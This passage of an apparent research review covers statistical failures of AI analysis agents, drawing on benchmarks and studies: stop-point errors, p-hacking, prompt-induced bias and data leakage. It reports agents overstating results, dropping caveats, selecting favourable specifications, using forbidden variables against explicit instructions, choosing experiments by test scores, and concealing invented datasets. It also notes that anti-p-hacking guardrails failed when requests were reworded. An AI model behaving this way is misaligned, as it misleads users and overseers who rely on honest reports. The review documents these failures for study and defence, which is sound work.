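Peng and colleagues asked certified quality-control experts to read a sample of the reports without telling them which model had written each one. Three experts judged each of 60 decisions by 11 of the models, and the majority view counted. They found that the agents acted on invalid evidence at 47% of the stop points they reached (interval 31% to 61%), meaning that their reports stated a conclusion that the failed check had ruled out or recommended an action based on one.

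The sample included 32 stop decisions where the agent had run a forbidden analysis. In 17, the agent relied on invalid evidence in its report. In the other 15, it withheld the result or used an alternative that the experts accepted.

The experts also found that six of the 20 reports from cases where the agents were right to continue claimed too much. When the experts judged whole decisions by what the reports said, they rated 50% of the stop decisions and 75% of the decisions to continue as correct. That gap of 25 points compares with 73 points under the automatic score on the same sample. Both measures show a weakness at stop points, but the automatic score exaggerates what a reader of the reports would face.

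An agent can also state a caveat early in a report and omit it later. One agent computed a performance index for an unstable process and warned that the data didn't describe a single process. In the summary, it presented the same index as a finding about long-term performance, without the warning.

### When several tests are defensible

Statisticians often disagree about the right test, so an agent may lose points for a reasonable choice. For example, one of Miao and colleagues' practice tasks compares the response times of two groups of web servers over 200 requests, a few of them very slow. A Mann–Whitney test, which uses ranks, gives a p-value of 0.018. Welch's t-test, which compares averages and allows for unequal variances, gives 0.071. Only the Mann–Whitney result is significant at the 0.05 level.

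The answer key favours Mann–Whitney, which is suited to testing whether requests to one group tend to take longer. But a company that pays for total computing time cares about the average, including the very slow requests. Welch's test compares averages, although a few extreme values can make it unreliable in a sample of this size. In one version of the prompt, the question is only whether response time "differs" between the servers, which fits either reading.

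StatQA's answer key lists every method that applies, so a model doesn't have to guess which one is expected, but it gets no credit for naming only one of several valid tests.

P-Bench doesn't score the choice of method. Miao and colleagues reason that an unsuitable method will usually give a p-value far from the reference. That is often true, but a suitable method can do the same. Suppose another sound analysis of the Indian therapy trial gave a p-value of 0.4 instead of 0.876. Neither result would be evidence that the therapy worked, but the z-scores differ by about 0.7, so the second analysis would fail the Strict test. A poor method can also give a p-value near the reference by chance. The Strict score is therefore best read as agreement with one expert analysis, and the true rate of bad statistics is probably lower than the failure rate.

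This objection is weaker in the cancer example. An analyst could defend a linear regression there by showing that the result holds without the extreme points. Those points had already appeared in GPT-5.4's analysis, but it still gave an answer that depended on them.

DMAIC-Bench accepts a list of alternative methods at each step. The researchers extended the list after an early round of expert review, for instance by allowing Welch's test when two groups have unequal variances. The benchmark's thresholds are fixed, however. In one task, a measuring instrument had to distinguish at least five categories of part and scored 4.82. Two of the three experts thought this was too close to five to rule out using the instrument for a rough comparison. The experts agreed with the benchmark on 39 of 40 decisions to stop and 16 of 20 decisions to continue.

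The standards are also stricter than common practice. In a private collection of 155 improvement projects, only 16 of 63 studies of measuring instruments applied the rule about five categories. No person has attempted the DMAIC-Bench tasks, so we don't know how much better a quality engineer would do.

### Not knowing the rule and not acting on it

An agent that doesn't know how outliers affect a regression needs different help from one that has just written a warning about them. Readers can't distinguish the two from a final p-value, but they can from the log of GPT-5.4's cancer analysis and from DMAIC-Bench's record of which diagnostics the agents had computed correctly.

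An agent may also know that a check has failed without knowing what the failure rules out. Peng and colleagues explored this by giving three OpenAI models 16 extra genetics tasks. In some tasks, the people with a disease and the people without it came from separate ancestral groups. Any genetic difference between the ancestral groups would then look like a cause of the disease, and no adjustment could correct for this because the separation was complete.

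When the instructions gave the thresholds and also explained what a failed check ruled out, the three models made the right stop decision 62 times out of 72 across all the genetics tasks. On the industrial tasks, the same models were right about a quarter of the time. The two sets of tasks differ in several other ways, so the explanation may not account for the whole difference. When only the explanation was removed from the genetics tasks, correct stops on the first attempt fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. The whole drop came from the genetic association tasks, where correct stops at the ancestry check fell from four out of six to none.

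This suggests that agents sometimes appear to disregard warnings because they don't understand them. That can't be the whole explanation, because nine of the ten errors made with the full instructions came after a correct diagnostic that called for stopping.

The experiment with different instructions supports the same conclusion. Giving DeepSeek-v4-pro the rules improved its results, but first giving it permission to stop did not, as we might expect if it lacked or failed to recall the knowledge of which checks mattered. GPT-6 Astra improved most with permission, which fits a model that detected the failed checks but prioritized finishing the job. This reading is plausible but tentative, because it rests on only two models and GPT-6 Astra's correct continuations unexpectedly dropped under the rules.

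Agents can also disregard the test result itself. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents read too much into estimates that weren't statistically significant and relied on whichever of several tests gave the most favourable answer.

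## Choosing among several defensible analyses

In the web-server example, the Mann–Whitney test gave a significant result and Welch's t-test didn't, although a statistician could defend either test. If an agent runs both and reports only the significant result, the p-value is computed correctly, but a reader who doesn't know about the other test will think the evidence is stronger than it is.

An analysis specification is one full set of choices about data, variables, model and test. Even a simple question allows many specifications. For the parcel company, two meanings of "last year", two ways of averaging, two ways of treating parcels still in transit and three tests give 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24. P-hacking means trying several specifications and reporting one because its result is significant. It doesn't require bad intentions. An analyst who corrects an analysis only until it gives the expected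 answer has also chosen the method by its result.

### Ten chances at a false positive

When there is no effect and the assumptions hold, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time and avoids one 95% of the time. Ten independent tests all avoid one with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Ten specifications applied to the same table are not independent in this sense, as ten separate experiments would be, because they share most of their rows and therefore most of their random error. If all ten always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would still be 5%. For most searches on a single dataset, the chance is somewhere between 5% and 40%.

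An agent whose code contains only one test can still have the same 40% chance of a false positive as if it had run ten. Suppose delivery times changed in none of the parcel company's ten equally noisy regions. The agent plots all ten, picks the region with the largest change and tests only that one. This test comes out significant whenever any of the ten would have, so a false positive is as likely as if the agent had tested them all.

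### A search with nothing to find

*Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used randomised experiments, in which chance decides who gets a treatment, to measure how much this kind of search matters when agents do it.

Suppose a shop gives a random half of its customers a discount and compares what the two halves spend. The comparison is fair but noisy, because some customers always spend a lot. The shop can reduce the noise by adjusting for past spending. It could use orders from the last 90 days, orders from the last year or the average order size, all legitimate because they predate the discount.

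He and colleagues took real records of racing drivers, classified ads, Amazon products and users of a beer-review site, and randomly assigned an imaginary treatment that did nothing, so any significant effect was a false positive. Eleven models, from a list of twelve that includes GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, each analysed 240 such experiments. Over ten rounds, the model wrote an adjustment, saw the estimated effect and p-value on the complete data, and could try something else. It then had to tell a product team whether the effect was significant.

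| How the model arrived at its analysis | False positives, range across models | False positives, all models |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rounds of search on the complete data | 9.6–12.5% | 11.1% |
| Analysis fixed before each batch of data | 5.4–7.9% | 6.8% |
| First analysis only, no search | not given | 7.5% |

The search produced a false-positive rate of 11.1%, about twice the nominal 5%. Ten independent tests would have produced a rate of about 40%. The search's rate was much lower because the ten analyses of each experiment used the same outcomes and the same random assignment. Solving $1 - 0.95^k = 0.111$ gives $k \approx 2.3$, so ten rounds raised the false-positive rate about as much as two or three independent tests would.

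The search itself accounts for less than a doubling, since the models' first analyses already gave 7.5%. Part of that may be due to chance in the assignments. In a larger check with 2,000 new assignments and a real effect, the batch method's 95% intervals contained the true effect 94.9% to 95.0% of the time, as they should.

The batch method works by controlling the order of events. The software splits the experiment into ten batches. Before it reveals the outcomes of batch 4, the agent has to commit to an adjustment, using only what it learned from batches 1 to 3 and some earlier data. The software then records the estimate for batch 4 permanently. The agent can use batch 4 to improve its adjustment for batch 5, but it can't go back and reanalyse batch 4. The final estimate is the average over batches, weighted by size:

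$$\hat{\tau} = \sum_{t=1}^{10} \frac{n_t}{N}\,\hat{\tau}_t$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of people or items in batch $t$, $N$ is the total, and $\hat{\tau}_t$ is the batch's estimated effect. Once the agent has committed to an adjustment, only the random assignment can move $\hat{\tau}_t$, and it does so equally in both directions. Each batch estimate is therefore right on average, however the agent chose the adjustment.

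He and colleagues confirmed that the order made the difference. They took the adjustments the models had proposed under the batch rule, applied them to the complete data and reported the most significant result. The false-positive rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

This protection depends on random assignment with known probabilities and on outcomes the agent hasn't seen yet. Much of the data people give agents, such as last year's sales or a published survey, meets neither condition.

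### When both answers are right

All the specifications in the zero-effect experiment estimated the same quantity, but specifications often estimate different ones. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents (100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6) about seven billion records of trades and price quotes for a large American stock fund from 2015 to 2024. The agents independently tested six hypotheses about how the market had changed, including one about trading volume.

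Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found it had grown by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6% a year. Both can be right, because dollar volume is the number of shares multiplied by their price. If the price rose by roughly 11% a year, dollar volume would grow by about 6% a year (0.954 × 1.11 ≈ 1.06) even as the number of shares traded fell.

This one choice accounted for 95% of the variance in the agents' volume estimates. The middle half of all estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that made the same choice it spanned at most 0.25 points.

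After the agents reviewed each other's work in writing, 42% changed their measures, but the spread of estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. Of the agents that had used dollars, 87% switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. The agents gave no analytical reason for switching, so they appear to have been imitating the reports. On other hypotheses, this kind of copying did produce agreement, which a user could easily mistake for confirmation.

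### How much the request matters

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) fixed the estimand in advance to rule out disagreements like the one about volume. Its agents worked on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI tools change how long programming tasks take, and whether television news makes people's policy views fit their ideology more closely. The football question has a human benchmark from an earlier project, in which 20 of 29 research teams found significant evidence of bias.

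The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B 4,946 times in total, using five versions of the instructions. One version was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. The other two encouraged the agent to look for supporting results, one mildly and one strongly.

Agents still reached different results when the estimand was fixed. On the television question, estimates ranged from negative to positive, depending on which background variables and regression method the agents used, and how they calculated standard errors and pooled election years. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was 34 percentage points higher on the television question, and 66 points higher on the programming question, under the instructions that most strongly encouraged a finding of support than under the most sceptical ones.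 Simply calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

In a February 2026 working paper, *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues at Stanford University examined whether the two agents would hunt for statistically significant results. According to He and colleagues' summary, the agents had guardrails against this, but the guardrails failed when the researchers reframed the request. An agent that refuses an openly improper request may therefore still comply when the same request is worded more respectably.

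### Estimates or verdicts

Two studies give conflicting explanations of how an agent's conclusion becomes biased. Both used survey data to examine whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question 73 human teams had already analysed.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) 20 times each under every set of instructions. With neutral instructions, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in two of 20 runs. When the researchers asked for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20.

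The slanted instructions barely changed the estimates, but they did change how the agent drew a conclusion from them. The average share of a run's models that showed a significant negative effect went from 18.7% under neutral instructions to 26.0% under slanted ones, a difference within the margin of error. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as declaring support if at least four of six coefficients were negative and significant. Under slanted instructions, eight of 20 did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule declared support.

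Codex moved much less, from three supportive verdicts to five. When the researchers only told the agents that they believed immigration weakens support for social policies, neither agent's average estimate changed noticeably. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found that telling an agent what it believed was enough to shift its estimates. They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, a short paragraph describing its supposed view and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, seeing the earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 models for its report. For each of four questions, they gave 20 agents one view and 20 the opposite view.

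On immigration, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.020 on average. Human researchers with opposing views had differed by 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. Scrambling the data to remove any real relationship still left a gap of 0.008.

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Their searches then diverged. Two agents fitted a similar simple model and both saw a mostly negative association. The agent with anti-immigration views took it as evidence. The agent with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries had distorted it, and added controls. That was a good reason to add controls, but the other agent had the same reason and didn't add them. The agents widened the gap further by choosing to report the models that suited their assigned views.

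The two studies measured different things, which explains some of the conflict. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the models in a run, while Miao, Pritchard and Zou looked at the one the agent chose to report. Suppose an agent fits 100 models, half with an effect of +0.01 and half with −0.01. The average is zero whatever the agent believes, but the agent can report either effect, and the average can't show this selection.

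It isn't the whole explanation, because in the second study the models the agents fitted along the way also diverged. The ten compulsory rounds may have contributed by giving each agent many chances to react to unwelcome results. The studies also used different Claude models. The evidence supports both routes, and an agent that must search for a long time before picking one estimate probably has more room for bias in the estimate itself.

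### Whether agents vary more than people

As with the repeated eye-disease runs, agreement between agents means little if they all make the same choices. If agents varied as widely as human teams, a few dozen runs might show how much a conclusion depends on the choice of specification. The studies also conflict on whether agents vary that widely.

In the immigration study, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates over 20 neutral runs and Codex produced 359, compared with 342 from a random sample of 20 human teams. But many of Claude Code's estimates were repeated checks of one preferred model. Its largest group of identical specifications had 18 members, while the largest human group had three.

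Alizadeh and colleagues also compared pairs of specifications using the Jaccard similarity, the number of choices two specifications share divided by the number of choices made by either. For example, if two analyses both use a jobs question and linear regression, but one uses the number of immigrants and the other uses yearly immigration, they share two of four choices and score 0.5. The median similarity was about 0.45 for both humans and Claude Code, and 0.70 for Codex. By this measure, Claude Code varied about as much as people and Codex varied less, although the paper's abstract describes Codex as matching human diversity. Both agents also used a narrower range of countries than the human teams.

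Gao and Xiao found less variety among agents than among people. All 150 of their agents estimated change over time by fitting a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of teams in the original human study used relative changes. The wording of the task may have encouraged the trend line, so the uniformity doesn't necessarily come from the agents' own habits.

Different models also tend to choose different methods. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation, which measures whether one price movement predicts the next, while every Opus agent used the variance ratio. To measure volume, 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents, which ran GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone who used only Codex would have seen nearly all the agents agree that volume was falling. Using models from several companies is a better way to find alternative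 methods than running one model many times, but it still misses any method that none of them uses.

### What a record of every attempt would show

A specification gives the same p-value whether it is the agent's first attempt or its hundredth. Selective reporting therefore cannot be detected from any single execution, including a rerun of the final script that reproduces the number exactly.

Reviewing the final report doesn't help much either, because reviewers can't see the 99 models that the analyzing agent left out. Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave a reviewing agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, a summary of each reported analysis like the one a published paper would contain. It found no major methodological error in 137 of 160 analyses (86%), and the pass rate was similar for both sides of each question. People with doctoral-level training in statistics checked 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers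 per analysis, and 31 passed by majority vote. The human reviewers agreed only weakly, so a pass isn't strong evidence of quality.

Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the full transcript of each run. It rejected 53% to 57% of runs whose instructions encouraged the agent to search for support, and 21% to 23% of the others. These rejections narrowed the differences in conclusions but didn't remove them. The comparison with the summary-only review is only approximate, because these agents had been told to search for support and may have done so more blatantly.

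A useful record would list every specification the agent fitted, in order, with its result and the reason for trying the next one. A reader could then see whether the agent stopped as soon as it reached significance, and could correct for the number of tests. For ten tests of the same null hypothesis, requiring a p-value below 0.05/10 = 0.005 keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. This threshold is stricter than necessary when the tests are correlated.

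A large enough record of specifications also shows how unusual the reported result is. Miao, Pritchard and Zou collected 4,392 specifications of the immigration question that had passed review, from agents with opposing views and agents with no view. Of these, 71% gave a negative estimate. The central 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so for this question the choice of specification created more uncertainty than the sampling of people did.

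From such a collection they calculate what they call an m-value, for "multiverse". For a reported result $t_0$ and results $T$ from the collected specifications,

$$m = 2 \times \min\{P(T \le t_0),\ P(T \ge t_0)\}$$

One human team reported a strongly negative effect with an m-value of 0.03. The m-value here is twice the share of specifications that gave a result at least as negative, so 0.03 corresponds to about 66 of the 4,392 specifications. Of the human teams' significant results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results.

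A low m-value doesn't prove that a result is wrong. The team may have been one of the few to handle a real problem correctly, and the collection contains only the analyses the agents tried. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that never appeared in the collection.

The whole collection of analyses can also be hard to interpret. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, asks what a reader should conclude from a "glorified robustness analysis" of this kind. Averaging the two volume results would give growth of 0.75% a year, which describes neither dollars nor shares. The user has to decide whether the question was about dollars or shares.

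The record also has to cover more than one session, because a complete log of one run may not show that there were others. An agent run in Miao, Pritchard and Zou's study took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so a user could start 20 runs for under $34 and keep only the one with the answer they preferred.

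## Leakage of test or future data into training

An agent building a predictive model has good reason to try many versions and keep the one that scores best on held-out data, although doing the same with hypothesis tests would be p-hacking. This selection works as long as the score estimates how well the model will do on new cases. Leakage gives the model information it won't have in real use, so its score can improve while its performance on new cases stays the same or gets worse.

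### Four ways to leak

Suppose the parcel company wants to predict, as each parcel leaves the depot, whether it will arrive late. The simplest mistake is to let test parcels into the training data:

`model.fit(all_parcels); score(model, test_parcels)`

The model was trained on the answers for the parcels it has to predict. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this overlap leakage. It is harder to spot when the agent copies the rare late parcels to balance the data before splitting the table, because copies of one parcel then end up in both the training and test sets. *Navigating Pitfalls* (Kumar, Lones and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in data with several samples per person, where a random split puts samples from the same person in both sets.

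An agent can also process the data before splitting it:

`train, test = split(fill_gaps(all_parcels, median(all_parcels)))`

If an agent computes a median before splitting the data and uses it to fill gaps in the training rows, the filled values depend partly on the test rows. This breaks a textbook rule but usually changes the score little. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) cites a companion study of 2,047 datasets in which such preprocessing raised the score by at most 0.005, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Choosing columns before the split can inflate the score more, because the agent compares each column with the outcome, including the outcomes in the test rows.

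A test set also loses its value if the agent keeps going back to it:

`best = max(models, key=lambda m: score(m, test))`

Suppose an agent tests forty versions of a model on the same 400 parcels and reports the best score. If each version is right 80% of the time, chance moves each score by about two percentage points, and the best of forty independent scores will typically be around 84%. The agent then reports 84% for a model that will be right 80% of the time next month. Real versions resemble one another, so the gap is usually smaller. Roth puts the typical inflation from repeated use of a test set at 0.040, eight times the largest inflation from preprocessing.

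Prediction-time leakage comes from a variable that nobody records until after the prediction has to be made:

`model.fit(train[["distance", "weight", "failed_attempts"]], train["late"])`

Drivers record failed delivery attempts after the parcel has left the depot, so this column is empty when the company needs the prediction. The split is fine, but the test parcels come from the same finished records, with the column filled in, so it inflates the test score as well as the training score. Testing on another batch of old parcels would give the same inflated result. The error would show only when someone ran the model on parcels that hadn't left yet.

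### Why the score misleads the agent

Leakage raises the score that the agent is trying to improve, so the agent has a reason to prefer the mistake, which is usually not true of errors such as averaging the wrong column.

*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that builds models for Kaggle competitions. In one competition, the task was to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship were `Transported`. In a run without a leakage check, the agent built new features from that target column. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8% on the validation data but fell from 80.3% to 73.4% on the real test data, so an agent that sees only the validation score will keep the worse model.

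Leaking columns can be selected without a language model. Forward selection is a simple algorithm that starts with no columns and repeatedly adds whichever one raises the validation score most. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran it on simulated hospital data with three leaking columns. It picked all three in each of ten simulated datasets, adding the first at step 2.8 on average. The algorithm can't read column names or misunderstand instructions, so selecting by score was enough to produce the error.

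### AUROC and AUPRC

LeakBench concerns models that predict which patients will die in hospital. Its results depend on two scores, both calculated from a list of patients ranked by predicted risk. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died ranks above a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

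AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is more sensitive to false alarms near the top of the list. A common way to calculate it is to go down the list, note at each death what share of the patients so far died, and average those shares:

$$\text{AUPRC} \approx \frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

Here $D$ is the number of deaths and $r_k$ is the position of the $k$-th death on the list. Guessing gives a value roughly equal to the share of all patients who died.

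Suppose ten of 1,000 patients die, and a model ranks 20 survivors first, then the ten deaths, then everyone else. Each death ranks above 970 of the 990 survivors, so the AUROC is 0.98. The deaths are in positions 21 to 30, so the precision at each death runs from 1/21 to 10/30, and the AUPRC, which averages these values, is 0.21. If the agent then adds a leaking column that moves the ten deaths to the top, AUPRC rises from 0.21 to 1, but AUROC rises only from 0.98 to 1. Someone watching only AUROC would see a small, believable improvement.

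Bao and colleagues also found that leakage raised AUPRC more than AUROC. In their simulated data, a model with leaking variables had an AUPRC of 0.45, which fell to 0.27 when they refitted it without those variables, while AUROC differed by about 0.06. In 430,731 real admissions from the public MIMIC-IV dataset, leakage raised AUPRC by 0.38 and AUROC by 0.07. The real data are better evidence because the researchers set the size of the simulated leak to match one from their earlier work.

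The leak also inflated the model's estimated benefit to care. Suppose doctors give extra attention to every patient with a predicted risk of at least 5%, which implies that they would accept 19 false alarms to catch one death. In MIMIC-IV, after a deduction for false alarms, the leaking model appeared to be worth 13.8 correctly flagged deaths per 1,000 admissions, while the refitted model was worth 8.5. A hospital that bought the leaking model because of its test results would get less benefit than it expected.

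Leaking also raises an agent's score if its target is AUPRC. When Bao and colleagues set forward selection to maximise AUPRC instead of AUROC, it still chose every leaking column in all ten datasets. AUPRC does make the leak easier for a person to see, but only if they have a clean model for comparison.

### LeakBench's hospital tasks

Each task in LeakBench has a fixed prediction time, $t_{\text{pred}}$, and every variable has an availability label. If hospital staff record variable $j$ at time $t_j$, then

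$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and a model may use only variables with $A_j = 1$.

In the simulated data, the model has to predict at admission, when age is known but length of stay, procedures and complications that develop in hospital are not. In MIMIC-IV, the prediction comes 24 hours after admission, so the model can use the first day's blood tests but not the last ones of the stay, which for a dying patient may come from the final hours. A third dataset covers about 1.8 million admissions to 12 Chinese hospitals, whose records mark which diagnoses the patient already had on arrival. There, an agent running on the small open model qwen2.5:14b built a leaking model whose AUPRC fell from 0.28 to 0.14 without the leaks.

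LeakBench also checks whether predicted risks match observed death rates, whether the agent reports results for each hospital, and how it handles unfamiliar cases, among other things. But an agent fails if its analysis has leakage, however well it does on the other checks.

For the main experiment, the agents inspected simulated data with Python and then submitted a choice of variables and model. Each condition had ten runs, each on a different simulated dataset. Under the open instructions, the agent had to maximise AUROC, with no mention of when the prediction would be made. A second version told it to predict at admission and use no later information. In August, the researchers also tried adding a warning that software would audit the result for leakage, and finally let that software send feedback to the agent. The table gives the number of runs that leaked:

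| Model and month (2026) | Open instructions | Admission-time rule | Rule and warning | Feedback from checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | not run |
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
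| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra leaked data in every run without a sentence about the prediction time, and in none with it. But with only ten runs, the true leakage rate with the sentence could still be as high as 31% (the upper end of the 95% interval).

It is debatable whether the agents made a mistake under the open instructions. Their task was to get the highest AUROC, and using length of stay raises AUROC. Bao and colleagues therefore describe this as a badly specified objective and don't attribute intent to the agents. But a doctor who asked for a mortality model would be unhappy with one that requires how long the patient stayed as an input, and would probably think it too obvious to mention that the model shouldn't use it.

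Claude Fable 5.1 did infer the prediction time in three runs of a small side test. It confirmed that the leaking variables raised AUROC, then left them out because they wouldn't be available at admission. The test ran in Claude Code with only the data and the task in the folder, so it isn't directly comparable with the other results. Claude had leaked in all four runs of an earlier manual test that presented the task differently. The three clean runs show that an agent can infer the prediction time, but they don't establish how often Claude does.

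The August results are more worrying because DeepSeek V3 used forbidden variables in nine of ten runs despite an explicit instruction not to. They are also less well documented, since the researchers no longer have the full logs. Both the models and the software used to access them changed between August and September. Newer models may follow instructions better, but this comparison can't separate that from the other changes.

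Software failures can also look like leaks. When the program couldn't read an agent's answer, it used every variable, including the forbidden ones. In an early September batch, this happened in seven of DeepSeek's ten runs under the open instructions. Bao and colleagues counted those runs separately, raised the step limit from five to eight and ran a new batch, which is the one in the table. They decided this after seeing the first batch, but its readable answers followed the same pattern, with leaks in all three under the open instructions and in none of the eight under the rule.

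### Tracing a variable to its sources

An obvious defence is a list of forbidden column names. Bao and colleagues tested it by renaming the leaking columns, for example changing length of stay to `severity_index`. The list caught the leak in all ten runs before the renaming and in none afterwards. Forward selection chose the same columns both times because it did not use their names.

LeakBench's own checker uses provenance, a record of the columns from which each variable comes. A variable that combines several columns is available only when all of them are:

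$$A_{\text{derived}} = \min_j A_{\text{source},j}$$

If an agent adds a first-day blood test to the number of procedures and calls the result `risk_score`, the two sources have labels 1 and 0. The score gets the lower label, 0, so the checker rejects it. The checker also rejects any constructed variable whose sources the agent hasn't declared. It caught a real case in an early Claude run, where the agent had used a leaking variable to build new count variables. Renaming made no difference, and the checker flagged all ten runs.

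Once the checker has flagged a variable, ordinary code can drop it and refit the model. This removed the leak every time in the simulated task. Bao and colleagues also tried sending the problem back to an agent running on qwen2.5:14b. When told only that its submission had failed, the agent didn't fix the leak in any of three tests, even after three rounds. When told that every variable must exist at the prediction time, it removed all the leaking variables in one round each time, although the feedback didn't name them.

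The checker made no errors on 90 test submissions, but the researchers had written those submissions to fit its rules. It accepts a false declaration, so an agent that names clean source columns for a leaking variable will pass. It also misses leakage from code that processes all the patients together before the split. The labels have to come from someone who knows when staff fill in each field, and independent clinicians haven't yet checked the labels for the real hospital data.

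### AI-scientist systems and their test data

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two agents that carry out a whole machine-learning project, from the idea to the written paper. They looked for four problems: poor choice of benchmark, peeking at test data, misuse of metrics, and selecting experiments by their test results. Both systems ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2.

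The researchers invented a task so that no model could have memorized the answers. Each item is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted or rejected. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system must learn the rule from labelled examples.

To detect peeking, they secretly reversed a random 20% or 30% of the test labels. With 30% reversed, a model that has learned the rule perfectly agrees with only 70% of the labels. It can't predict which labels were reversed, so a score well above 70% would suggest that the test labels had reached the model.

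Luo and colleagues found no peeking in 20 runs of each system, even though some scores were above the ceiling. In five runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. Three of those runs scored 100% where the ceiling was 70% or 80%, which is possible if the new dataset has no reversed labels. Agent Laboratory scored 71% against a ceiling of 70% in a run that used a subset. The one-point excess is unremarkable, because chance would move a score on 500 random test items by about two points.

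In another run, Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset to speed up training or prototyping, according to its logs. Its papers did not disclose the subset or the invented data, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left out such changes too. A reader would have assumed that the 100% score was on the benchmark the user supplied.

The test for peeking reveals little about seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs, which scored below 54% on a task where guessing gives 50% and so had learned almost nothing from any data. The test would also miss a system that tries many models and keeps the one with the best test score, because a model that wasn't trained on the test data can't get far above the ceiling on 10,000 test items.

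The researchers tested for that separately. They took five experiments from the same project, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test data alike, and had the system choose one. Then they reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose as before. Each column in the table covers 200 choices:

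| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

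The AI Scientist v2 never chose the experiment with the worst validation score when given the original scores, but chose it about half the time once that experiment had the best test score. A good test score doesn't justify that choice. A careful researcher might still set aside a model that does well in validation and badly on the test, because it may have a bug.

This leak comes from the design of the systems, whose software passes test scores to the step that compares experiments. The test set therefore serves as a validation set, and no untouched data remain for the final estimate. Withholding the test scores until the system has selected an experiment would fix this.

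The other two problems, in the choice of benchmarks and accuracy measures, looked more like carelessness than an attempt to inflate results. When Agent Laboratory had to pick four benchmarks from a list of 20, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 was more selective, and the share of its choices that were the easiest benchmarks rose from 18.0% when it saw no earlier results to 47.1% when it saw the best scores others had supposedly achieved. When two accuracy measures were equally valid, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first, and it often reported the less flattering one. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code, because an automated auditor found these problems far more reliably with them than with the paper alone.

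### Leaks in generated code

In *ML2B*, Trofimova, Shamina and colleagues (2025) looked for leakage in 2,520 programs that GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote for Kaggle competitions. Their static analyser, which examines code without running it, flagged fewer than 10% of the programs. After the researchers removed obvious false alarms, about 4% still had a possible leak.

That figure is low partly because the benchmark makes leaking difficult. The agent must write separate functions for training, preparing new data and predicting, and the training function never receives the data used to score the model. An agent writing an ordinary script has no such barrier. The analyser also can't detect prediction-time leakage, so the true rate in these programs could be higher.

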